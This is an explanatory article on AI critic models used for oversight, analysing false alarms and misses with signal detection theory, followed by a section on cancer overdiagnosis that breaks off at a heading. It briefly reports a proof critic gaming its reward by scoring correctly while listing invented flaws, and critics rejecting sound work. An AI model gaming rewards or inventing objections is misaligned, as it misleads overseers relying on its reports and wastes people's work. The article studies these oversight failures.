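# AI critics that always find something wrong, and the cost of false alarms in oversight

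## What AI critics do and how they can be wrong

An AI critic is a model that examines another model's output and reports flaws in it, gives a verdict on it, or both. The output might be a computer program, a mathematical proof or a summary of a news article, and the model that wrote it is called the generator. AI companies use critics because their systems produce more work than people can check, and some of that work is hard for anyone to check. Critics can mistakenly approve flawed work or object to sound work, and changes that reduce one of these mistakes tend to increase the other.

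### What a critic takes in and gives out

The basic design goes back at least to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on several linked tasks. In the base task, the model answered a question, usually by summarizing one aspect of a passage. In the critique task, the model received a question and an answer, and criticized the answer in ordinary prose. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

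Earlier work separated the verdict from the criticism. In one yes-or-no task, the critic judged whether an answer contained any flaw, and in another it judged whether a given critique was valid and helpful. Later critics often return the verdict and the criticism together. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of chip designs written in Verilog, and asked each for a verdict ("correct", "buggy" or "abstain"), its confidence and a short reason.

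Saunders and colleagues worked on scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. If human raters don't check answers carefully, a model trained on their ratings may learn to write answers that look good but have systematic flaws. A critic helps when checking a reported flaw takes less effort than finding it, as is usually the case for a bug in a program. Checking isn't always easier, though. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a question about how to solve climate change may lead to economic questions that are no easier to settle.

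The volume of code to review has since become another reason to use AI critics. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated code reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, as well as every change made inside it.

### Three uses

Saunders and colleagues asked people to find as many problems as they could in a summary, and showed some of them eight model-written critiques. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more problems. On model-written summaries, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, against 54% without critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. People who believed bad critiques would produce the same pattern, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writers had planted a subtle flaw. People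 with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without them, and the writers judged a similar share of all the criticisms valid in both conditions (71% and 73%). This is decent evidence that the critiques helped people find real flaws. It shows very little about how critiques affect people's judgments of sound work, because every summary in that check had a flaw.

The judge can also be a model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge answers from stronger ones, with and without a critic. With the critic, the judges in three of the five pairings endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected right answers about as often as without it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adding it made no difference.

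**Supplying a reward.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring process gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. This works without a correct answer for the model to copy. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to one problem, and three earn a reward of 1 while five earn 0. A common method compares each solution's reward with the average of the eight, then shifts the model towards the three and away from the five. After many such steps, the model (which researchers call the "policy") produces more of whatever earns reward, whether or not the designers intended it.

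The reward can come from several places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. Where a problem has a definite answer, a simple program can compute the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared final answers in mathematics with known results and ran the model's code against prepared tests. A verifier is any program or model whose accept-or-reject verdict serves as a reward or as a check that work must pass. A critic can act as a verifier, and for some tasks, such as writing proofs, there are few alternatives because there is no final number to look up. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a critic to list the problems in a proof and then score it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and used the score to train the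 model that writes proofs.

**Guiding revision.** The critic's feedback goes back to the generator, which tries again. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe this loop as response, critique and refinement. They distinguish two abilities the critic needs: judging whether the response is right and giving feedback that helps improve it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model's critiques improved a stronger model's answers on reasoning and alignment benchmarks, though the improvement depended heavily on the quality of the critiques.

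These uses draw on different parts of the critic's output. A reward usually depends only on the score, so a bad explanation goes unnoticed if the score is correct. A generator revising its work acts on the explanation. A human reviewer reads both and spends time on each comment. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that one critic shouldn't do every job. They accept an over-sensitive checker in training, but want the AI reviewer that developers see to avoid false alarms, even if it catches somewhat fewer bugs.

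### Four outcomes and a trap in the naming

If work is either flawed or sound, and the critic either objects or approves, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The work is flawed | The work is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The critic objects** | Hit | False alarm (papers on training rewards: "false negative") |
| **The critic approves** | Miss (papers on training rewards: "false positive") | Correct approval |

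The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can have opposite meanings in different fields. A doctor or a security engineer would call the detection of a problem a positive result. Researchers who work on training rewards call acceptance the positive result, because the reward goes to work that the verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, defines a false positive as rewarding an incorrect response and a false negative as rejecting a correct one. Elasky and colleagues use the terms in the same way. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that a language model searching for errors has "no structural protection against false negatives", meaning that it may reject valid solutions, not that it may overlook mistakes. Mahmud counts buggy code as the positive case, but avoids the confusion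 by writing "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

Some critics mostly reject correct work, while others mostly accept errors. Mahmud gave twelve models equal numbers of buggy and correct chip modules, and together they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, the three best judges erred more often by accepting wrong answers, which made up roughly 60 to 65% of their errors. Gupta and Joshi find both patterns across the literature. A program that compares answers as text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", while software tests often pass incorrect programs. In their reading, which error is more common depends more on what the verifier checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

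### Three kinds of bad objection

The table treats every objection as a bare verdict. Critics also give reasons, and these can be bad in different ways. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and returns 0 if the list is empty. The generator writes this:

```python
def average(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The function does what the user asked.

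**An invented flaw** is a reported problem that does not exist. For example, a critic might report that the function crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero, when the `if` line catches that case before the division. An invented flaw can also start from a true observation. The function never checks that the items in the list are numbers, but the user said they would be and didn't ask for a check. A critic that rejects the function for this has invented a requirement. Mahmud repeatedly found models rejecting correct chip designs for lacking a particular timing, reset style or coding convention that was not in the specification. Models rejected other correct designs because they misapplied the rules of the language the designs were written in.

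**A nitpick** is a true remark about something too minor to be worth acting on. For example, the critic might say that `xs` is an uninformative name. That might be worth changing in a library that hundreds of people maintain, but not in a script that one person will run twice. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, and note that pointing out such things can do more harm than good. Checking the facts won't filter out nitpicks, because they are true. (Doctors face a similar problem in overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused harm.) For this reason, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had their raters answer separate questions about nitpicks and "fake" problems. Whether a nitpick amounts to a false alarm depends on the verdict that goes with it.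 A critic that mentions the name but approves the function has made no error in the table above, whereas one that withholds approval over the name has raised a false alarm.

**A right verdict for a wrong reason** is possible when the function is flawed. For example, changing `/` to `//` makes Python round the result down, so the average of 1 and 2 comes out as 1 instead of 1.5. If the critic again complains that the function crashes on an empty list, the complaint is still false, but the function is flawed, so anyone who scores only the verdict will count the critic as correct. A developer who follows the complaint will look at the `if` line, find nothing wrong with it, and quite possibly leave the rounding error in place.

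AI critics sometimes correctly call a module buggy but give the wrong reason, though good critics rarely do. Mahmud audited all 1,309 cases in which a model had correctly called a module buggy and found that 94% of the explanations named the real defect. The exceptions came mostly from models that reject a lot or review badly. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed legal syntax and never mentioned the reset.

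*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) describes a milder version, in which the reviewer correctly identifies a symptom but misdiagnoses its cause. One model flagged a loop that stopped too early but attributed the error to missing logic instead of a misused value. A repair based on that diagnosis could easily go wrong.

Training can encourage critics to invent flaws. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their proof critic for matching human experts' scores. They saw that the critic could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score while listing problems that did not exist. They then added meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score.

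### The critic that objects to everything

If 10 out of 100 functions are flawed, a critic that objects to all 100 catches every flaw. But each objection has only a 10% chance of being right, the same as if the critic had picked a function at random, and the user still has to check all 100. A critic that approves everything is equally useless, though it never raises a false alarm.

An objection tells the user something only if the critic objects more often to flawed work than to sound work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

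$$\text{odds of a flaw after an objection} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The hit rate is the share of flawed work that the critic objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that it objects to. If a critic objects to everything, both rates are 100%, so the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is 1, and an objection doesn't change the odds that the work is flawed.

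Comparing two of Mahmud's reviewers shows why counting only the bugs caught is misleading. GPT-4.1 flagged 112 of the 114 buggy modules and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 (without extended thinking) flagged 110, so GPT-4.1 is slightly better by that measure. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 67 of the 114 correct modules, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2. An objection from GPT-4.1 therefore multiplies the odds of a bug by about 1.7, compared with about 55 for one from Claude Haiku 5.5, though the second figure is rough because it rests on only two false alarms.

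A critic can also object to everything by design. Saunders and colleagues made their model critique every answer it received, even a perfect one, so the existence of a critique gave the reader no information about the answer. That information had to come from two yes-or-no tasks, in which the model estimated whether the answer contained a flaw and whether the critique was helpful. The first estimate could determine whether to ask for a critique, and the second whether to keep it.

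## Signal detection theory: ability to see flaws versus readiness to object

A critic that rejects a lot of sound work may be bad at telling flawed work from sound work, or it may tell them apart fairly well but object on slight evidence. Signal detection theory separates these two faults. Statisticians and psychologists developed it in the early 1950s for problems such as hearing a faint tone in noise, and Green and Swets set it out in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). It applies to any task in which someone sorts two kinds of thing on uncertain evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its uses. *Detection Theory* (Macmillan, Creelman and Hautus) provides flowcharts, tables and software for applying it.

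### Two overlapping distributions and a threshold

In signal detection theory, everything a critic notices about a piece of work combines into one number, the strength of the evidence that the work has a flaw. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a foggy street, where the sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume combine into one impression of whether someone is coming. For a code reviewer, the evidence might be an odd loop limit, an unused variable and a resemblance to a familiar bug. A language model need not store any such number. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, uses the theory to measure language models' performance, not to explain how they work inside.

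The evidence of a flaw varies from item to item. Sound work can look suspicious because it solves the problem in a roundabout way, and flawed work can look clean. In the standard version of the theory, the evidence is normally distributed for both sound and flawed items, with the same standard deviation but a higher mean for flawed items. The two distributions overlap, so some flawed items look less suspicious than some sound ones.

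The critic objects whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate is the share of the flawed curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the sound curve above it. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time is to make the curves overlap less.

Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. The lower c is, the less evidence a critic needs before it objects, so a critic with a negative c objects readily.

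Both follow from the two error rates. Put the midpoint at zero, so that sound work averages −d'/2 and flawed work averages +d'/2, and let Φ(x) stand for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are

$$H = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\left(-\frac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

The function z reverses Φ: it turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. (In Excel it is NORM.S.INV.) Applying z to both equations gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other removes c, and adding them removes d':

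$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

If d' is 0, the critic objects to flawed and sound work at the same rate. Textbooks measure the criterion from different points. Landy measures it from the mean of the "no signal" curve, so when d' is 2, Landy's threshold of 1 is c = 0 here.

Among Mahmud's chip reviewers, GPT-4.1 has a d' of about 1.9 and a c of about −1.2 by these formulas, while Claude Haiku 5.5 has a d' of about 3.9 and a c of about 0.1. So GPT-4.1 was much worse at telling buggy modules from correct ones and much readier to object. These estimates are rough too, because some of the rates are based on only two errors.

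### The curve that a moving threshold traces

Suppose d' stays at 2 while the threshold, c, is lowered. At c = 1, the critic catches 50% of flawed items and objects to 2% of sound ones. These rates rise to 84% and 16% at c = 0, and to 98% and 50% at c = −1. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the critic never objects, to the top right, where it always does. If the critic has no sensitivity, the curve is a straight diagonal between those corners. As d' grows, the curve bulges towards the top left corner, where a perfect critic would be.

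A critic's operating point is the pair of rates it produces. Changing the threshold moves that point along the curve, while changing the sensitivity moves the critic to a different curve.

The curve is steep at first and then flattens. Moving from c = 1 to c = 0 raises the hit rate by 34 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 14. Moving from c = 0 to c = −1 raises the hit rate by only 14 points and the false-alarm rate by 34. The critic catches the easily visible flaws first, and to find the rest it has to object to more and more ordinary-looking work.

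The area under the curve measures sensitivity without depending on any one threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked flawed item produces stronger evidence of a flaw than a randomly picked sound one. For d' = 2, this is about 92%. A researcher can also measure it directly by showing the critic both items and asking which one has the flaw. The critic only has to compare them, so its readiness to object doesn't affect the result.

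### A worked example with 1,000 items

The hit rate is the share of flawed items that a critic flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags. When flaws are rare, sound items far outnumber flawed ones. For example, a critic with d' = 2 might examine 1,000 items, of which 50 are flawed.

| Criterion | Hits (of 50 flawed) | False alarms (of 950 sound) | Total objections | Precision |
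|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 25 | 22 | 47 | 54% |
| c = 0 | 42 | 151 | 193 | 22% |
| c = −1 | 49 | 475 | 524 | 9% |

Precision is the share of objections that are correct. At c = 0, a 16% false-alarm rate on 950 sound cases produces about 150 false alarms, while an 84% hit rate on 50 flawed cases produces 42 correct objections, so nearly four in five objections are wrong. Lowering the criterion to −1 yields about 7 more correct objections and about 324 more false alarms, roughly 48 for each extra flaw found.

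Whether that many false alarms are worth tolerating depends on the flaw. Making 48 wasted checks would be absurd to catch awkward wording in a memo, but it might be worth it to catch a bug that could expose a hospital's patient records.

### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how much each error costs. Let p be the base rate (the share of items that are flawed), and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. For an item with a given strength of evidence, approving it risks a miss and objecting to it risks a false alarm. The critic should therefore object when

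$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{evidence}) \times \text{cost of a miss} > P(\text{sound} \mid \text{evidence}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If missing a flaw is R times as bad as raising a false alarm, a critic should object whenever the chance of a flaw is above 1/(1 + R). With R = 19, that threshold is 5%, so a critic using it will raise some objections that are nearly 95% likely to be wrong.

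To turn this into a position for the threshold, use Bayes' rule to split the chance of a flaw into the base rate and the evidence from the item itself. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, the height of the flawed curve at that point divided by the height of the sound curve. The critic should object when the likelihood ratio is greater than

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

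For two normal curves with equal spread, the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is $e^{d'x}$. Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the best criterion:

$$c^{*} = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'} = \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{1-p}{p} - \ln\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}}\right]$$

Landy derives the same rule with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. This version is useful when even a correct objection has a downside, such as the time someone spends reading it. The rule then depends on how much worse a miss is than a hit, and how much worse a false alarm is than a correct approval.

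The worked example has 19 sound items for every flawed one, so the criterion c = 0 is best when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, since the two terms in the brackets then cancel. For c = −1 to be best, a miss has to be 19 × e², or about 140, times as bad. Once a miss is more than about 48 times as bad, c = −1 results in less expected harm than c = 0, but until that ratio reaches about 140, a criterion between the two results in even less.

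If a missed flaw and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion is about 1.5. The critic then catches only 16 of the 50 flaws and raises about 6 false alarms. Its accuracy is 96%, barely better than the 95% it would get by approving everything. Tuning a critic for accuracy when flaws are rare therefore produces one that hardly ever objects.

The best threshold is higher when signals are rare and lower when missing one would do serious harm. These considerations conflict in Landy's example of airport security, where almost no bag contains a bomb but missing one would be a disaster. In such cases, people tend to move their threshold in the right direction, but not as far as the formula requires.

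The formula also divides by d', so a weaker critic needs a more extreme threshold. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, compare this to walking barefoot through a cluttered room. It makes sense to walk more cautiously with the light off, even though the number of obstacles and the pain of stepping on one stay the same. Suppose a miss is 140 times as harmful as a false alarm and the critic's d' is only 1. Its best criterion is −2, where it objects to 99% of flawed work and 93% of sound work. That critic would look broken, but any higher threshold would do more harm.

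Some evidence suggests that people adjust in this way. Lynn and Barrett reanalysed an experiment in which participants earned points for spotting angry faces. Those with lower sensitivity tended to use more extreme thresholds (the correlations were modest, at 0.26 and 0.48), and those closer to the best threshold for their own sensitivity earned more. Whether an extreme threshold is a fault therefore depends on the critic's sensitivity, the base rate and the harm done by misses and false alarms.

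### Precision falls as the generator improves

A critic's precision, the share of its objections that are right, can fall sharply when the generator improves, even if the critic stays the same. With d' = 2 and c = 0, a critic reviewing 1,000 items, 200 of them flawed, makes 168 hits and raises 127 false alarms, so its precision is 57%. With 50 flawed items, precision is 22%. With 10, there are about 8 hits and 157 false alarms, and precision is 5%. The number of false alarms changes much less than the number of hits because most of the items were sound to begin with, while the number of flawed items fell from 200 to 10.

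The critic's hit and false-alarm rates are the same as before, though a developer who reads its objections would probably conclude that it had got worse. The best threshold has changed. If a miss is always 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold rises from about −0.8 with 200 flawed items to 0 with 50 and 0.8 with 10. A critic whose threshold was right for last year's generator may therefore be much too ready to object to this year's output.

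Raising the threshold only partly restores precision. With 10 flawed items and the criterion at its new best value, the critic makes about 6 hits and 34 false alarms, so 14% of its objections are right. This calculation holds d' fixed, but results are probably worse in practice because a better generator is likely to stop making obvious mistakes first, leaving flaws that are harder to see. Only a more sensitive critic can find those without many more false alarms.

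### What accuracy hides

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, depends on both sensitivity and the criterion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates this with a memory test in which people see 25 faces and later have to pick them out from 25 new ones. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, so 84% of their answers are correct. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, so 74% of their answers are correct. Both have a d' of 2, so by this measure their memories are equally good. Their accuracy differs because the first person's criterion is c = 0 and the second's is c = −1.

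Critics with different sensitivity can also have the same accuracy. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound items, a critic with d' = 1.28 and c = 0 catches 74% of the flawed items and rejects 26% of the sound ones, so its accuracy is 74%. A critic with d' = 2 and c = −1 has the same accuracy but could reach 84% just by raising its threshold to c = 0. The first critic would lose accuracy if its threshold moved in either direction, so it can improve only by getting better at telling flawed items from sound ones.

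Real models show a similar pattern. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well language models decide whether a request needs an external tool, such as a search engine. Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored almost the same on one benchmark (0.65 and 0.64). But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often without need. Any instruction that helped one would probably hurt the other.

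Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift of this kind in models acting as critics. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The critics also read excerpts from customer reviews. The researchers varied how elaborate an account of the recommending model's checks the critics received, and whether each excerpt carried a label naming the restaurant it described. Without the labels, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with the most elaborate ones. The hit rate stayed at 99% or above while the false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity did not decline (d' was 2.42 without an account and 2.68 with the most elaborate one), but c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, meaning the critics had become readier to object. The rise in false alarms is firmer evidence than the d' values, because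 when a critic catches nearly every flaw, one or two more misses can change d' noticeably.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that, with half of their items flawed, the more suspicious critics were worth using only if a miss did at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Flaws are usually rarer in real work. If the critics' hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same with 50 flawed items in 1,000, the break-even ratio would be 19 times as high, or about 285.

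Low sensitivity and a misplaced criterion need different remedies. A critic with low sensitivity needs more training, a more capable underlying model or better evidence, such as the results of running the code, because adjusting its threshold only trades false alarms for misses. A critic with a misplaced criterion needs a different threshold, and raising its sensitivity is a poor substitute. If d' rose from 2 to 3 while c stayed at −1, the critic would still reject 31% of sound work, about twice the share that a critic with d' = 2 rejects at c = 0.

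The distinction between sensitivity and threshold has mattered in factory inspection and radiology. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their threshold changes, so the remedies in use target the threshold and would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity were declining. In 1949 the radiologist Garland drew attention to colleagues who read the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that this was partly because their thresholds differed. Radiologists then began to examine every image with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

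It isn't always clear in advance whether a change to a language model will affect its sensitivity, its criterion, or both. Dong and colleagues shifted models' criteria by adjusting their internal activity, with no significant change in sensitivity. Cacioli expected temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to have the same effect, but it changed both.

Other single-number summaries have the same weakness as accuracy. Youden's index, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.68 for the example critic at c = 0 and 0.48 at c = −1, although d' is 2 in both cases. The index is still the right measure for some purposes, such as analyzing how a faulty reward affects learning.

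### When the assumptions fail

The formula for d' assumes that evidence varies as much among flawed items as among sound ones. This is doubtful for critics, since flaws range from glaring to nearly invisible. Suppose the evidence from sound work has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence from flawed work has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67. If the critic's threshold gives it a 50% false-alarm rate, its hit rate is 88% and the formula gives d' = 1.2. If it raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 2%, its hit rate is 50% and the formula gives d' = 2.0. The critic therefore appears much more sensitive even though only its threshold has changed.

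Researchers can check for this by measuring the critic at several thresholds, for example by treating each level of its stated confidence as a separate cut-off. If the spreads are equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli made this plot for three small language models answering trivia questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The slopes ran from about 0.5 to 0.8, which means the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. These figures may not carry over to critics, because the models were judging their own answers rather than looking for flaws in another model's work, but they are a good reason not to assume equal spread.

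Two other measures work better when the distributions have unequal spread. One, $d_a$, divides the distance between their averages by a combination of their standard deviations. The other, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't require the distributions to have any particular shape. Both need more than one pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

Unequal spread also affects the best decision rule. Landy shows that the wider curve is higher at both extremes, so the ideal critic would object to work that looked either extremely suspicious or implausibly clean. This often makes little practical difference. In the example above, if flawed and sound work are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the lower cut-off is 3.4 standard deviations below the average for sound work, and almost no work falls below it.

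**A single scale of evidence.** A critic may apply different thresholds to different kinds of work. For example, a critic might review equal numbers of essays and programs with d' = 2 for both, but c = −1 for essays and c = 1 for programs. Its pooled hit rate is 74% and its pooled false-alarm rate is 26%, which give d' = 1.28 and c = 0. These pooled figures make a fairly good critic that is too harsh on essays and too lenient on programs look like a mediocre one with a neutral threshold (assuming flaws are about equally common in both kinds of work, and misses and false alarms do similar harm). Separate figures for each kind of work would reveal the 
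difference in thresholds.

**Gradual evidence.** Signal detection theory assumes that evidence comes in degrees, but some flaws may be all or nothing: the critic either notices that a program uses the wrong variable or doesn't. Psychologists have long debated models in which the observer guesses whenever it detects nothing, and the ROC curve consists of straight lines. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 items, 50 of them flawed. It finds 40 of the flawed items and sees nothing wrong in the other 960, of which 10 are flawed. If someone tells it to object more often, it can only guess among those 960, so each extra objection has about a 1% chance of being right, compared with 5% for an item picked at random from the original 1,000.

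Because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, it depends on the flaws in the test as well as on the critic. A critic that objects to 16% of sound work has a c of 0 if the flaws are subtle and d' is 2. Its c falls to −1 if the flaws are blatant and d' is 4, even though it treats sound work exactly as before. Dong and colleagues argue more generally that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels is relative to the benchmark's mix of examples, so researchers can't compare it across benchmarks.

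**A clear line between flawed and sound.** Every calculation above also requires someone to have sorted the work correctly into flawed and sound. This is easy when a program crashes. When a program has only minor defects, the hit and false-alarm rates depend on how serious a defect must be for the sorter to call the program flawed.

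## Overdiagnosis in medicine and what it says about trivial criticism

A more sensitive critic makes fewer mistakes about whether a defect exists, but it may also find more defects that don't matter. Cancer screening has the same problem, and doctors have studied it for decades.

In *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, Welch and Black (2010) define overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused symptoms or death. This differs from a false positive, where a test suggests cancer but the patient turns out not to have it. An overdiagnosed patient does have a tumour that meets the pathologist's definition of cancer, but it never grows, or grows so slowly that the patient dies of something else first.

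A follow-up test can usually expose a false positive but not an overdiagnosis, because doctors can't tell at the time which tumours are harmless. Overdiagnosis can be proven only if a patient goes untreated and then dies of another cause. Doctors therefore tend to treat everyone, including people whom treatment can only harm.

False positives are much more common than overdiagnosis. Of every 1,000 women who have a mammogram each year from age 50 to 60, Welch and Black estimate that 200 to 500 will have at least one false alarm, 2 to 10 will be overdiagnosed, and one will avoid dying of breast cancer. They still consider overdiagnosis arguably the most important harm of early detection, because unnecessary treatment can have lifelong effects, while the effects of a false alarm mostly pass.

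### How finer tests find harmless disease

Overdiagnosis requires a large number of harmless abnormalities, which Welch and Black call a reservoir, and some activity that detects them. Autopsies of people who died of other causes indicate the reservoir's size. In one Finnish study, pathologists sliced the thyroid glands of 101 people at 2.5 mm intervals and found cancer in 36% of them. Many of the tumours were narrower than that, so the pathologists estimated that thin enough slices would reveal cancer in nearly everyone. Yet Welch and Black put the lifetime risk of dying of thyroid cancer, or having it spread to distant organs, at about 0.1%.

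The amount of disease doctors find therefore depends partly on how hard they look. In Japan, a first round of lung screening with CT scans found almost ten times as much cancer as chest X-rays had in the same population. Over the three-year programme, doctors found lung cancer about as often in people who had never smoked as in smokers, although smokers are at least 15 times as likely to die of it. This is hard to explain unless many of the extra cancers were harmless.

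Screening also finds a skewed sample of tumours, an effect called length-time bias. A perfect test given every two years will catch every tumour that is detectable for four years before causing symptoms, but only a quarter of those detectable for six months. Slow-growing tumours are therefore overrepresented among those that screening finds, and patients who have them would have lived longer anyway.

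Lead-time bias comes from measuring survival from an earlier diagnosis. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms at 67 and kill him at 70. If a scan finds it at 63 and treatment doesn't help, he still dies at 70, but he now counts as having survived five years after diagnosis.

Overdiagnosis inflates survival figures even more. If 1,000 people develop a dangerous cancer and 400 are alive five years later, the survival rate is 40%. If screening adds 2,000 people with harmless tumours, 2,400 out of 3,000 are alive and the rate is 80%, but the same 600 people have died. The population death rate avoids this problem because it divides deaths by everyone, whether or not they were diagnosed.

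Patients can be misled in the same way. Someone who has had a harmless tumour removed will often believe that screening saved their life, so more overdiagnosis can make screening more popular.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't cover the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound scans of the gland became common. According to MinnPost (2014), *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reported that the diagnosis rate had risen 15-fold in about two decades while the death rate had stayed flat. Almost all of the new cases were tiny tumours of a slow-growing type, and nearly everyone diagnosed had surgery.

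Later data show that thyroid cancer diagnoses changed much more than deaths did. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) found that new cases rose from 46.6 per 100,000 adults in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015. Deaths stayed between 300 and 400 a year throughout.

The surgery did lasting damage. Most patients need thyroid hormone for the rest of their lives. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes Ahn and colleagues' figures from the insurance claims of more than 15,000 patients: 11% had underactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium levels, and 2% had paralysed vocal cords. Kang and colleagues counted 7,694 people with these complications in 2013, about 20 times the number who died of thyroid cancer that year.

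Flat deaths could also mean that better treatment offset a real rise in dangerous cancer, but the improvement would have had to match the rise almost exactly. Differences between rich and poor also count against this explanation. In 2012 the richest fifth of adults had 148 new cases per 100,000 and the poorest fifth had 85, yet the poorest had the higher death rate. Richer people were also about twice as likely to have had a thyroid check. For lung cancer and stroke, which Kang and colleagues chose because they are harder to overdiagnose, richer people had lower rates of both diagnosis and death.

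Screening may have prevented some deaths. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, accept that overdiagnosis was the main cause of the 2012 peak, but show that the death rate had been falling since the early 2000s and that cancers that had spread to distant organs became rarer from 2010. Successful early detection would produce both trends. But the possible benefit is small compared with the number of diagnoses. In Kang and colleagues' data, the death rate fell from about 1.0 per 100,000 in 2006–2010 to 0.8 in 2011–2015, or roughly 75 fewer deaths a year, while there were about 28,000 more diagnoses in 2012 than in 2006.

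The fall in diagnoses led to a new dispute over whether doctors have begun to overlook dangerous cases. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) worry that they have. In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea*, they found that deaths per 1,000 patient-years fell from 1.94 among people diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 among those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for 2018. Most of the rise seems more likely to have come from doctors diagnosing fewer harmless tumours, which would leave the remaining patients sicker on average. Kim and colleagues note that earlier studies found the death rate in the general population still falling after diagnoses dropped.

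### How researchers estimate overdiagnosis

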